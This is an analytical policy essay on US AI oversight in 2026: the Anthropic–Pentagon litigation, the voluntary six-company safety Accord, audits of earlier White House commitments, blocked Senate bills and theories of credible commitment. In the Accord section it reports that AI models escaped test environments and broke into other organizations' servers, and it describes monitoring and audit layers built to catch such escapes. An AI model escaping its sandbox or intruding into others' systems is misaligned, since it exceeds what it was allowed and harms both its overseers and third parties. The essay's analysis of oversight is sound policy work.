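Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. The Pentagon conceded that it had skipped required steps.

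Anthropic also argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim, ruling that the company had mentioned a few purchasing statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The result is narrow because Trump was giving orders to his own agencies. An order to a private company about what it may release would be closer to Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

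The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the other designation and declined in April to suspend it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from doing work the military considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

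The rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable and deferred more to its judgment. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though congressional records describe the threats Congress was worried about.

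On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

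The case was still open in November. In the meantime, the September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work. Lin, however, ruled against the ban across other agencies and the wider boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal that decision.

### Control, punishment or both?

The dispute shows both. The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in controlling what its own systems did, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier. Ending the contract would have protected that interest. Banning Claude at agencies that had nothing to do with weapons, and telling contractors to drop Anthropic even for civilian work, did much more to hurt the company than to protect the military.

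The officials' behavior also makes punishment a better explanation for those wider measures. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Officials who believed the company might sabotage its models would have been unlikely to do either. The D.C. Circuit majority found the security concern reasonable, and officials may have sincerely held it, but they could also have wanted to make an example of a critic.

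The dispute is weak evidence that a strong president can keep AI safe. Anthropic wanted to limit what the military could do with AI, and the administration wanted those limits removed. Trump's supporters can fairly say that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the country fights, but that argument is about who should set the limits and doesn't show that Trump set any. The administration's pressure also failed to change Anthropic's position on either use.

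The export letter in June is better evidence, because the government was restraining a model it considered dangerous. Even so, a company watching both episodes could reasonably conclude that criticizing the administration is risky. Lin found that the government's actions had discouraged people from speaking. Amodei still published his essay in September, but he had a court order protecting his company and enough money to pay for the lawsuits. A smaller developer that noticed something alarming in its model might keep quiet, and a president who relies on his own judgment needs to hear from that developer.

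## What did the leader-led approach produce in the autumn of 2026?

Trump's approach produced an order renaming AI and a voluntary agreement with six AI companies, the Accord of September 29, 2026. By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Under the Accord, the companies police themselves, with help from outside auditors and their own boards. This departed from Trump's post 15 days earlier, which presented the president as the guardrail.

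### What the companies agreed to do

Trump signed the Accord with six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. The document is two pages long, and one page is for signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026).

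Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It watches for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and makes sure its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
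3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The line about hacking was a response to recent cases, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (half of the signatories), in which their models got out of a test environment or into someone else's systems. If an agent under test later reached the internet and broke into another company's server, the monitoring should catch it. The internal team should find out how it escaped and get the hole closed, and the auditor could stage a similar escape to check whether the monitoring detects it. If the managers did nothing, the board committee would still hear about it from other people.

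This is a sensible design, and the board committee matters more than it might seem, because an internal team can't do much if executives ignore it and it has nobody else to tell. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about safety months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. Directors can ignore warnings too, but they would find it harder to claim they hadn't been told.

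The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. For example, a company could set its alarm to go off only when a model attacks a hundred servers. If the model attacked ten, the alarm would stay silent as intended, and an auditor could pass the company without judging whether the model was safe.

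### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord has no penalty for a company that skips a layer, and it puts no one in charge of enforcing the promises. The government doesn't review the audits, and the companies don't have to publish them. The public might therefore never learn that a company had failed its audit or had never hired an auditor.

The phrase "should implement" leaves some doubt about how firm the promise is, since "should" can express a duty or a recommendation. The signatories also wrote that they were committing to the steps whether or not these became law, so it would be unfair to call the Accord mere advice. Still, a company that wanted a way out could cite the word "should".

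Early government access to models under Trump's June order is a separate arrangement and is also voluntary, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* explains. A company could therefore sign the Accord and withhold its models from the government without breaking either agreement. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the framework behind the early access secretive.

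The Accord creates work for auditors, but Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a tech auditor, argues that it also needs rules for the auditors themselves. Careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly. This is a real problem when the client picks the auditor, because a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to turn up something embarrassing. A company that only wants a certificate therefore has two reasons to hire someone careless. American accounting firms face a similar temptation when they audit public companies, but a federal board inspects their work and can bar them from the business.

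The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of AI development, though many of the executives at the White House had called for a slowdown, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). It covers part of the first step in Amodei's three-step plan, outside evaluation, and part of the second, common standards. It doesn't address the rate of progress or talks with China. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

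### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also calls the controls voluntary, and the two descriptions are compatible. A company that breaks a morally binding promise does something wrong and may lose people's respect, but nobody can take it to court for breaking the Accord.

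He also called the Accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Like the US Constitution, the Accord sets up bodies that are supposed to watch one another. But the Constitution protects people largely because courts can strike down what the government does, and no court can hold Meta to the Accord.

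A moral obligation can still affect what a company does. Employees at these companies have quit over safety and spoken to the press, and a signed promise gives them something specific to complain about. The Federal Trade Commission might also have a case against a company that advertised an audit and never had one. But the president now controls the commission, so the threat would be stronger against a company he disliked than against one he got along with.

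### The case for working with the companies

In the Accord, Trump and the executives wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". David Sacks said afterward that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. A reasonable argument for this approach is that the companies know their models better than any official does and can change a test the same day they find a flaw in it. Trump also got the heads of rival companies to agree on a list of controls about two weeks after his post, which Congress has never done.

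Even researchers who criticize voluntary agreements acknowledge that they have other advantages. The agreements work across countries with different laws, and they let companies try different methods and aim at more than reducing their legal risk. If one kind of audit turns out to be useless, companies can drop it without waiting for Congress to amend a statute.

The Accord could also make a later law easier to write. Its signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to put the steps into laws or regulations. By then lawmakers would know what the audits cost and which ones found anything, and companies that already pay for audits would have a reason to want their competitors to pay too. Amodei seems to have signed with this in mind, since he told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

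### The case against

Critics mostly accept the four layers but object that nothing enforces them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Shortly before the Accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) had described "soft law", meaning standards that nobody can enforce, as a useful temporary measure, but warned that governments might leave it in place indefinitely.

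That worry fits the Accord, because an agreement that looks like protection can reduce the pressure for actual protection. House Speaker Mike Johnson stood with the executives on the White House driveway that day and came to prefer a voluntary framework. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that ordinary people may react similarly, since reassuring statements made participants slightly less willing to sign a petition.

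The Reuters story in The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman then signed the Accord for OpenAI. The donation doesn't prove that he bought gentle treatment, and Amodei, whom the administration had spent much of the year fighting, got the same terms. But a president can have a political committee that takes money from executives of the companies he polices, which other officials who police companies would normally not be allowed to do.

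The defense of self-policing I find hardest to accept is that the companies already have enough reason to be careful. A rogue agent is embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits, but that was also true before the incidents that led to the Accord, and it did not prevent them.

### Renaming AI

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order has legal force but the Accord does not, so a company that skips its audit is only breaking a promise.

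The new name can confuse readers because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system much more capable than any human at nearly everything. In the Accord, the term just means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). So the Accord on Super Intelligence covers the models that companies were already selling and has no special provisions for superintelligence in the older sense.

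Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law, evidently because he thought it would not outlast his presidency otherwise. He had not asked for a law to preserve the four layers.

### How well companies kept their promises to Biden

Sixteen AI companies had already signed eight voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to look for flaws, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

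Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise about model weights, for instance, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

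A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest until it settled on a score for each.

The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Of the six companies in the Accord, all but xAI had also signed the earlier commitments.

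| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 16 | 53.3% |

The five average about 71%, a decent score that defenders of the Accord could fairly cite. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 73.3% and 66.7%, did not sign the Accord.

Some of the scores may be too low, though, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. In other ways the scoring was generous. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups,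 even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Secrecy probably explains some of the low scores. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two of the three practices, so a company can disclose something about its security without helping thieves.

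Under the Accord's second layer, each company should "empower an internal team". The 2023 commitments also included a promise to empower trust and safety teams. To score the point for it, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, did so. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't, despite their high total scores. A company can easily say that its safety team has power, and outsiders have trouble checking.

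The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The companies might have tested their models anyway to avoid releasing something embarrassing. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, and those in the second averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

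They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify what each company did. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, because it is easier to tell whether a company has hired an outside auditor than whether it has "advanced privacy". But it repeats an old mistake by not fitting the commitments to the company. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as companies that mainly build models.

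The Accord is a step backward on public verification. The 2023 signatories at least promised to publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests, which gave Wang and colleagues something to score. Anyone who tried to repeat their study on the Accord would depend on what the companies chose to release.

The two agreements also treat legislation differently. The 2023 signatories meant to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, while the Accord's signatories wrote only that a law might eventually make sense. The difference has been small in practice so far, because Congress didn't write the regulations that the 2023 companies were waiting for.

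### Audits since September

Two of the signatories had given outside evaluators access by mid-November. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its employees'. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

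Both arrangements go further than the Accord because they let the evaluators publish. But they are weak evidence that the Accord worked, because Amodei and Altman had both promised to admit outside evaluators more than two weeks before the White House signing. The better test is whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do something similar, and the Accord doesn't assign anyone to check.

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would soon name a new official to lead the White House's AI policy and that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He didn't say who might sit on it. A president can create an advisory board on his own, and a good one could be useful, for example by reading the audits that the public doesn't see. But the board could demand those audits only if it had the legal power to do so, and the president could abolish it whenever he liked.

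### The bills in Congress

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board and provide for access to models 45 days before their release, compared with 30 days in the June order. A statute could also make that access compulsory. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill.

John Kennedy of Louisiana, the Republican who had worried about "the Terminator risk", had his own bill on an AI kill switch, a way to shut a system down in an emergency. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, blocked it.

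Each senator could do this alone because the bills' supporters had asked for unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a senator asks the Senate to pass a bill immediately, without a debate or a recorded vote, and the bill passes unless a senator objects. The Senate passes most of its uncontroversial business this way because the normal route is slow. For most bills, the majority leader has to set aside floor time, and 60 senators have to agree to end debate before the final vote. A determined opponent can stretch that process to most of a week.

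An objection shows one senator's opinion and almost nothing about the views of the other 99. Some may have supported the bill, while others may have opposed it and been happy to let a colleague take the blame. Even a very popular bill can easily fail this way. If each of 100 senators had only a 2% chance of objecting, and they decided independently, the chance of no objection would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

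Sponsors often ask for unanimous consent expecting to fail, because the request puts an opponent on record and draws some attention to the bill. So the blocked requests don't show whether the Senate wanted an AI safety board or a kill switch.

A recorded vote is much better evidence of the Senate's mood than one senator's position. In July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have held back state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz had championed the provision, so his position alone would have been a badly misleading guide to other senators' views.

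Thune and Klobuchar's bill on catastrophic risks had better prospects than Warner's or Kennedy's because Thune decided what the Senate voted on. But it still needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Johnson preferred a voluntary approach, which was an obstacle in the House, and Trump's signature was doubtful because he thought no new law was needed.

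### How much of this was Trump's doing?

Trump clearly caused the renaming order, and he deserves much of the credit for the Accord. The companies could have written a similar document without him, since several already belonged to an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. But he got Zuckerberg and Huang, who had not been early backers of Amodei's essay, to sign alongside Amodei. He also shaped what they signed, since he could have asked for published audits while he had all six executives at lunch.

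It is much less clear that he caused the lack of a law. Congress had failed to regulate frontier AI for years before his post. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI with executives and researchers, and Biden was open to legislation, but Congress passed no broad AI law. Fewer than 2% of all bills introduced in that Congress became law.

Trump's own requests fared no better. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* recounts that in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to protect children from AI's harms, deal with the local effects of data centers and prevent censorship, among other things. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* objected that the request avoided the question of who would oversee the people in charge, and mocked its series of "Congress should" proposals. By September, Congress still hadn't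 passed a broad AI law. Since it didn't act quickly even when the president asked, his opposition can't be the main reason it failed to act in the seven weeks before an election.

The two blocked bills don't show Trump's influence either, because Cruz and Paul might well have objected even if he had never written the post. Cruz was pushing for lighter AI rules long before September, and in 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. Paul has opposed new federal powers for his whole career and votes against Trump more often than most Republicans do.

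But the effect of Trump's stance depends on what it is compared with. I doubt that Congress would have passed an AI law by December if he had said nothing about AI laws that autumn, but it might have if he had backed the Thune–Klobuchar bill. He would have had the majority leader on his side, a Democratic co-sponsor, several Republicans who had just said the danger was real, and AI companies that were asking for rules. Johnson would have found it awkward to refuse. Presidents rarely get such good conditions for passing a law, and Trump used them to get a voluntary agreement instead.

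### What changes in January

The Warner, Kennedy and Thune–Klobuchar bills and another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills would have to start over in committee.

They will do so in a new Congress, which Democrats won control of in November, according to Federal News Network. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, so Thune's bill will need their support as well as his. They will not be able to stop Cruz or Paul from objecting to a request for unanimous consent, since any senator can object. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto will take 67 votes there and 290 in the House if every member votes.

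Trump's position therefore matters more to legislation in 2027 than it did in the autumn of 2026. Even a Congress that badly wants an AI law can enact one only if he accepts it or many Republicans vote to override his veto.

The president has less control over investigations. A congressional committee doesn't need his agreement to subpoena documents or call AI executives to testify. The companies promised in the Accord to have outside auditors assess their controls and report the results to a board committee. If a Democratic chair asks for those reports, the public may learn which of the six companies have them.

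## What makes a promise to oversee AI believable, and how should rules be designed?

A politician's promise to oversee AI is believable when breaking it would harm them or be difficult. Economists and political scientists call this a credible commitment. Trump's promise to keep stopping AI companies from doing bad things is weak because he can drop it without asking anyone and it doesn't bind the next president. A law is usually stronger, but its strength depends largely on who enforces it and whether anyone can make them do so.

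### Why a sincere leader may break a promise

People may doubt a politician's promise because the politician may be lying. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave another reason for doubt, which applies even to policymakers who are sincere and well informed and who want what the public wants.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to live there and announces that it will never build levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build, and the army's engineers later put up the levees. The government may have meant what it said, and it acted sensibly at each step, but it still ended up with houses on the flood plain and had to pay for levees. A law against building there would have prevented this.

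In the paper's simplest version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ in two periods, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on the goal, S. People choose x₁ (whether to build) partly by guessing π₂ (whether the government will build levees). If the government waits until the second period to choose π₂, it takes x₁ as given and ignores how expectations of π₂ shaped x₁. Its choice is the best one overall only if those expectations had no effect on x₁, or if changes in x₁ don't affect S.

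A president who promises to block dangerous AI models has the same problem. Imagine that a company has spent billions on a model when a test finds a serious but uncertain danger. Customers are waiting, investors are nervous and a Chinese rival is close behind, so the president may reasonably allow the release with a few fixes. A believable threat to block the model would have led the company to design it more carefully from the start, but companies that expect approval will spend less on safety.

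Kydland and Prescott assumed that policymakers know how large the effects of their actions will be and when they will come, much like the smart president in Trump's post. The problem remains even then, because it comes from making the best choice at each moment. Intelligence helps a president do that, so a stubborn president who sticks to a plan might do better than a clever one.

A defender could answer that this is why Trump also asked for a strong president, one who keeps a promise even when doing so is painful. Such a president would help only if companies recognized in advance that the president would keep the promise.

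The argument applies when people make plans based on what they expect a government to do later. It is much weaker in an unforeseen emergency, when discretion has few drawbacks and may be essential.

### How English kings became better borrowers

North and Weingast (1989) wrote in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a ruler can make promises believable either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting limits that make them hard to break. They found that rulers had very rarely managed to build such a record.

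Reputation gives a king some reason to repay a loan, since lenders he cheats may not lend again. That reason is too weak when he needs money so badly that he hardly cares about future loans, as in a war where he could lose his throne. A president in his last term, facing a market crash or a Chinese breakthrough, might care as little about his reputation with AI companies.

England's early Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617, James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. His son Charles I cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders waited until 1628 for repayment.

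In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William III and set new limits on the Crown. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer fire judges who ruled against him. Parliament had just removed a king, so the threat to remove another was believable. Parliament also agreed to vote enough taxes to run the government, which gave the king less reason to break the new limits.

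Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Heavy borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, but the rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast took this as evidence that lenders had come to trust the government.

Other historians doubt that 1688 made so much difference. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarizes their objections that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution and that interest rates didn't fall sharply after it. North and Weingast's own figures include a loan at 14% in 1694, six years after the revolution. So the history illustrates how limits can make a promise believable, but it is poor evidence that they do so quickly.

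William also gained from the limits. He could borrow enough to fight a large war against France, which James I could not have done on his credit. A president might benefit in a similar way, because companies would have more reason to accept strict tests if they knew he couldn't quietly excuse their competitors.

### The price of backing down in public

Leaders can also raise the political penalty for breaking a promise by making it publicly. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) describes how leaders in an international crisis face "audience costs" at home if they back down, and how those costs grow as the confrontation continues. An opponent who knows this has more reason to take a public threat seriously.

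Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, tested how 1,127 American adults judge a president who makes an empty threat. They read about a country that invaded its neighbor. In one version the US president stayed out, and 33% disapproved. In the other he threatened to use force and then did nothing, and 49% disapproved. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the extra 16 points of disapproval were due to the empty threat.

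Tomz also interviewed British members of Parliament, and some of their answers support the case for a strong leader. When asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down, 32% chose the dictator. One reason they gave was that a dictator depends more on looking strong. Trump is not a dictator, but he has built much of his reputation on strength, so visibly giving in to an AI company might hurt him more than it would hurt a president with a milder image.

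However, people have to notice when a leader gives in. Trump's promise to keep stopping AI "people" is so vague that almost nothing could prove he had broken it. A promise that "no company will release a model that fails the National Security Agency's hacking tests" would be much riskier for him and therefore more believable.

Leaders know that they can face audience costs, meaning public disapproval for breaking a promise, and this gives them a reason to stay vague. Researchers who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 found hardly any, partly because leaders avoided threats that would commit them to act. They also found that the public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent. Audience costs apply only to the person who made the promise, so the next president can break Trump's promises and take pride in doing so.

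### When would a company invest in safety?

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how long a promise lasts. Suppose an AI company is considering spending $10 million on better security for its models. The spending pays off only if a rule still forces its rivals to do the same in five years, since otherwise they can undercut its prices. If the rule survives, the company gains $25 million before subtracting the cost. If the chance of survival is p, the company's expected net gain in millions of dollars is 25p − 10, which is positive if p is more than 40%.

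Suppose a president's pledge has an 80% chance of surviving each year and a law has a 95% chance. If the years are independent, the pledge lasts five years with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the law with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The company would expect to lose 1.8 by investing under the pledge and to gain 9.3 under the law, so it invests only under the law.

Other numbers can change the answer:

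| What changes | Chance of survival needed | Under the pledge | Under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 33%: doesn't invest | 77%: invests |
| The gain is 35 | 29% | 33%: invests | 77%: invests |
| The cost is 20 | 80% | 33%: doesn't invest | 77%: doesn't invest |
| The gain comes after 3 years | 40% | 51%: invests | 86%: invests |
| The gain comes after 10 years | 40% | 11%: doesn't invest | 60%: invests |

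A pledge can be enough when the safety measure is cheap or pays off soon. It may be enough for running one more test before a release, but a secure data center probably requires something stronger.

In practice, though, the risk that a pledge will be broken changes over time. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so a five-year plan made in the autumn of 2026 extends beyond his term. Even a company that was certain he would keep his pledge until then wouldn't invest if it thought his successor had less than a 40% chance of keeping it.

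The law also has weak points. Suppose it had a 50% chance of surviving one further event, such as an expiry date or the arrival of a president who might not enforce it. Its chance of still binding the rivals would fall from 77% to 39%, just below what the company needs.

The example treats money in five years as equal to money today. At an interest rate of 10%, a gain of 25 in five years is worth about 15.5 now, and the chance needed rises to 64%, which the law still meets. The example also leaves out other reasons companies have to be careful, such as lawsuits and embarrassment, and the fact that they have to obey a rule in force today even if they expect it to disappear. Companies that have already invested may also lobby to keep the rule, which would make it last longer.

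The most serious omission is the quality of the rule, since a law requiring every company to buy useless software would also score 77%.

### What happened to Biden's order

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation probably surprised few people. Trump had promised it during the campaign, as *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside* (Evenett, Fritz and Giardini, 2025) noted three days before the revocation, and the promise was very believable because he could keep it with one signature.

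A statute protects a policy from the next president only if it requires the policy. Biden's AI safety executive order made developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results. He based this duty on the Defense Production Act, as the Mercatus Center pointed out. The act allowed presidents to demand such reports but didn't require them to, so Trump could end the duty by rescinding the order. Work on proposed regulations stopped too, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

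Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). The agencies' finished reports mostly stayed in place, and so did many of the rules for the government's own use of AI.

In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's memo on federal agencies' use of AI with its own. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change. Agencies still had to name a chief AI officer, list their uses of AI and test "high-impact" systems before using them. But the new memo moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026, and its list of high-impact uses no longer covered election infrastructure.

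A footnote in the new memo, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gives one reason for the continuity. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the office to issue such a memo, so Trump's officials could rewrite Biden's version but couldn't leave agencies without one. Another reason is that Trump's first administration had started the lists of AI uses. The rules also applied to agencies and required little of AI companies.

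The AI Safety Institute, which tests models, had a legal basis separate from Biden's order, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. It survived the change of president, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward national security and competitiveness.

In June 2026, Trump issued an order to resume some of the abandoned work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that certain tasks in the new order resemble tasks in the one he had revoked. A company that hired people in 2024 to prepare safety reports for the government had little reason to keep them on between the revocation and the new order.

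### Seven ways to make oversight last

Each of the features below exists somewhere in American law, though mostly outside AI.

| Feature | Existing example | Who can undo or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | AI in Government Act of 2020 | Congress by repeal, or a president by neglect |
| Regulator with a fixed term | Federal Reserve governors, who serve 14 years | The president, at most other agencies |
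| Published audit | New York City's audits of hiring software | Nobody, once people have read it |
| Whistleblower protection | The Securities and Exchange Commission's reward program | Officials who ignore the tips |
| State law | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The state, Congress or a federal court |
| Court | Lawsuits by citizens under the Clean Air Act | Judges who find that nobody has the right to sue |
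| Expiring emergency power | National Emergencies Act of 1976 | Whoever has the power to renew it |

### Statutes and how they go out of date

Congress is slow to pass laws, but that slowness also makes them hard to undo. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) argues that Congress should take the lead on testing AI before release because executive action may lack legal authority and may not last. He also warns that a permanent system would stay fixed on "yesterday's threat models", and he wants any AI law to include expiry dates and compulsory reviews.

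A fixed technical threshold can become outdated as training methods improve. Biden's order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that learned to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations would not have had to report it. A statute can avoid this problem by requiring an agency to update the threshold every year.

Expiry dates are a blunter solution, and they make laws less durable. If an AI law lapses after four years, a hostile Congress can end it by doing nothing. A compulsory review with no expiry date seems better for the basic duties, because the old rule stays in force until Congress agrees on a new one. Expiry dates suit the details that are most likely to be wrong.

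### Regulators whom a president can fire

Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission seven-year terms and let the president fire them only for causes such as neglect of duty. Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025 without accusing her of neglect. He wrote that keeping her was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

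The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves little room for an independent AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treats an agency as executive when it carries out a law against private parties, which includes issuing regulations, judging cases within the agency and suing companies. An agency with the power to block a model would almost certainly do at least one of these, so the president could fire its leaders at will.

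The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to leave Lisa Cook in office for now, relying heavily on the country's long tradition of keeping central banking away from politics. A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Even Cook's protection is limited, because the ruling is interim and Trump may try to remove her again after giving her notice and a chance to respond.

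Congress might still be able to protect a body that only tests models and publishes the results. The Court did not settle the status of agencies that exercise no executive power, and it declined to define where that power ends. The president would control the separate agency that acted on the tests. He could ignore a bad result, but he couldn't keep the public from learning about it.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or require more than a bare majority for major decisions. On a commission where the president's party holds three of five seats, a four-vote rule would give the other party a veto.

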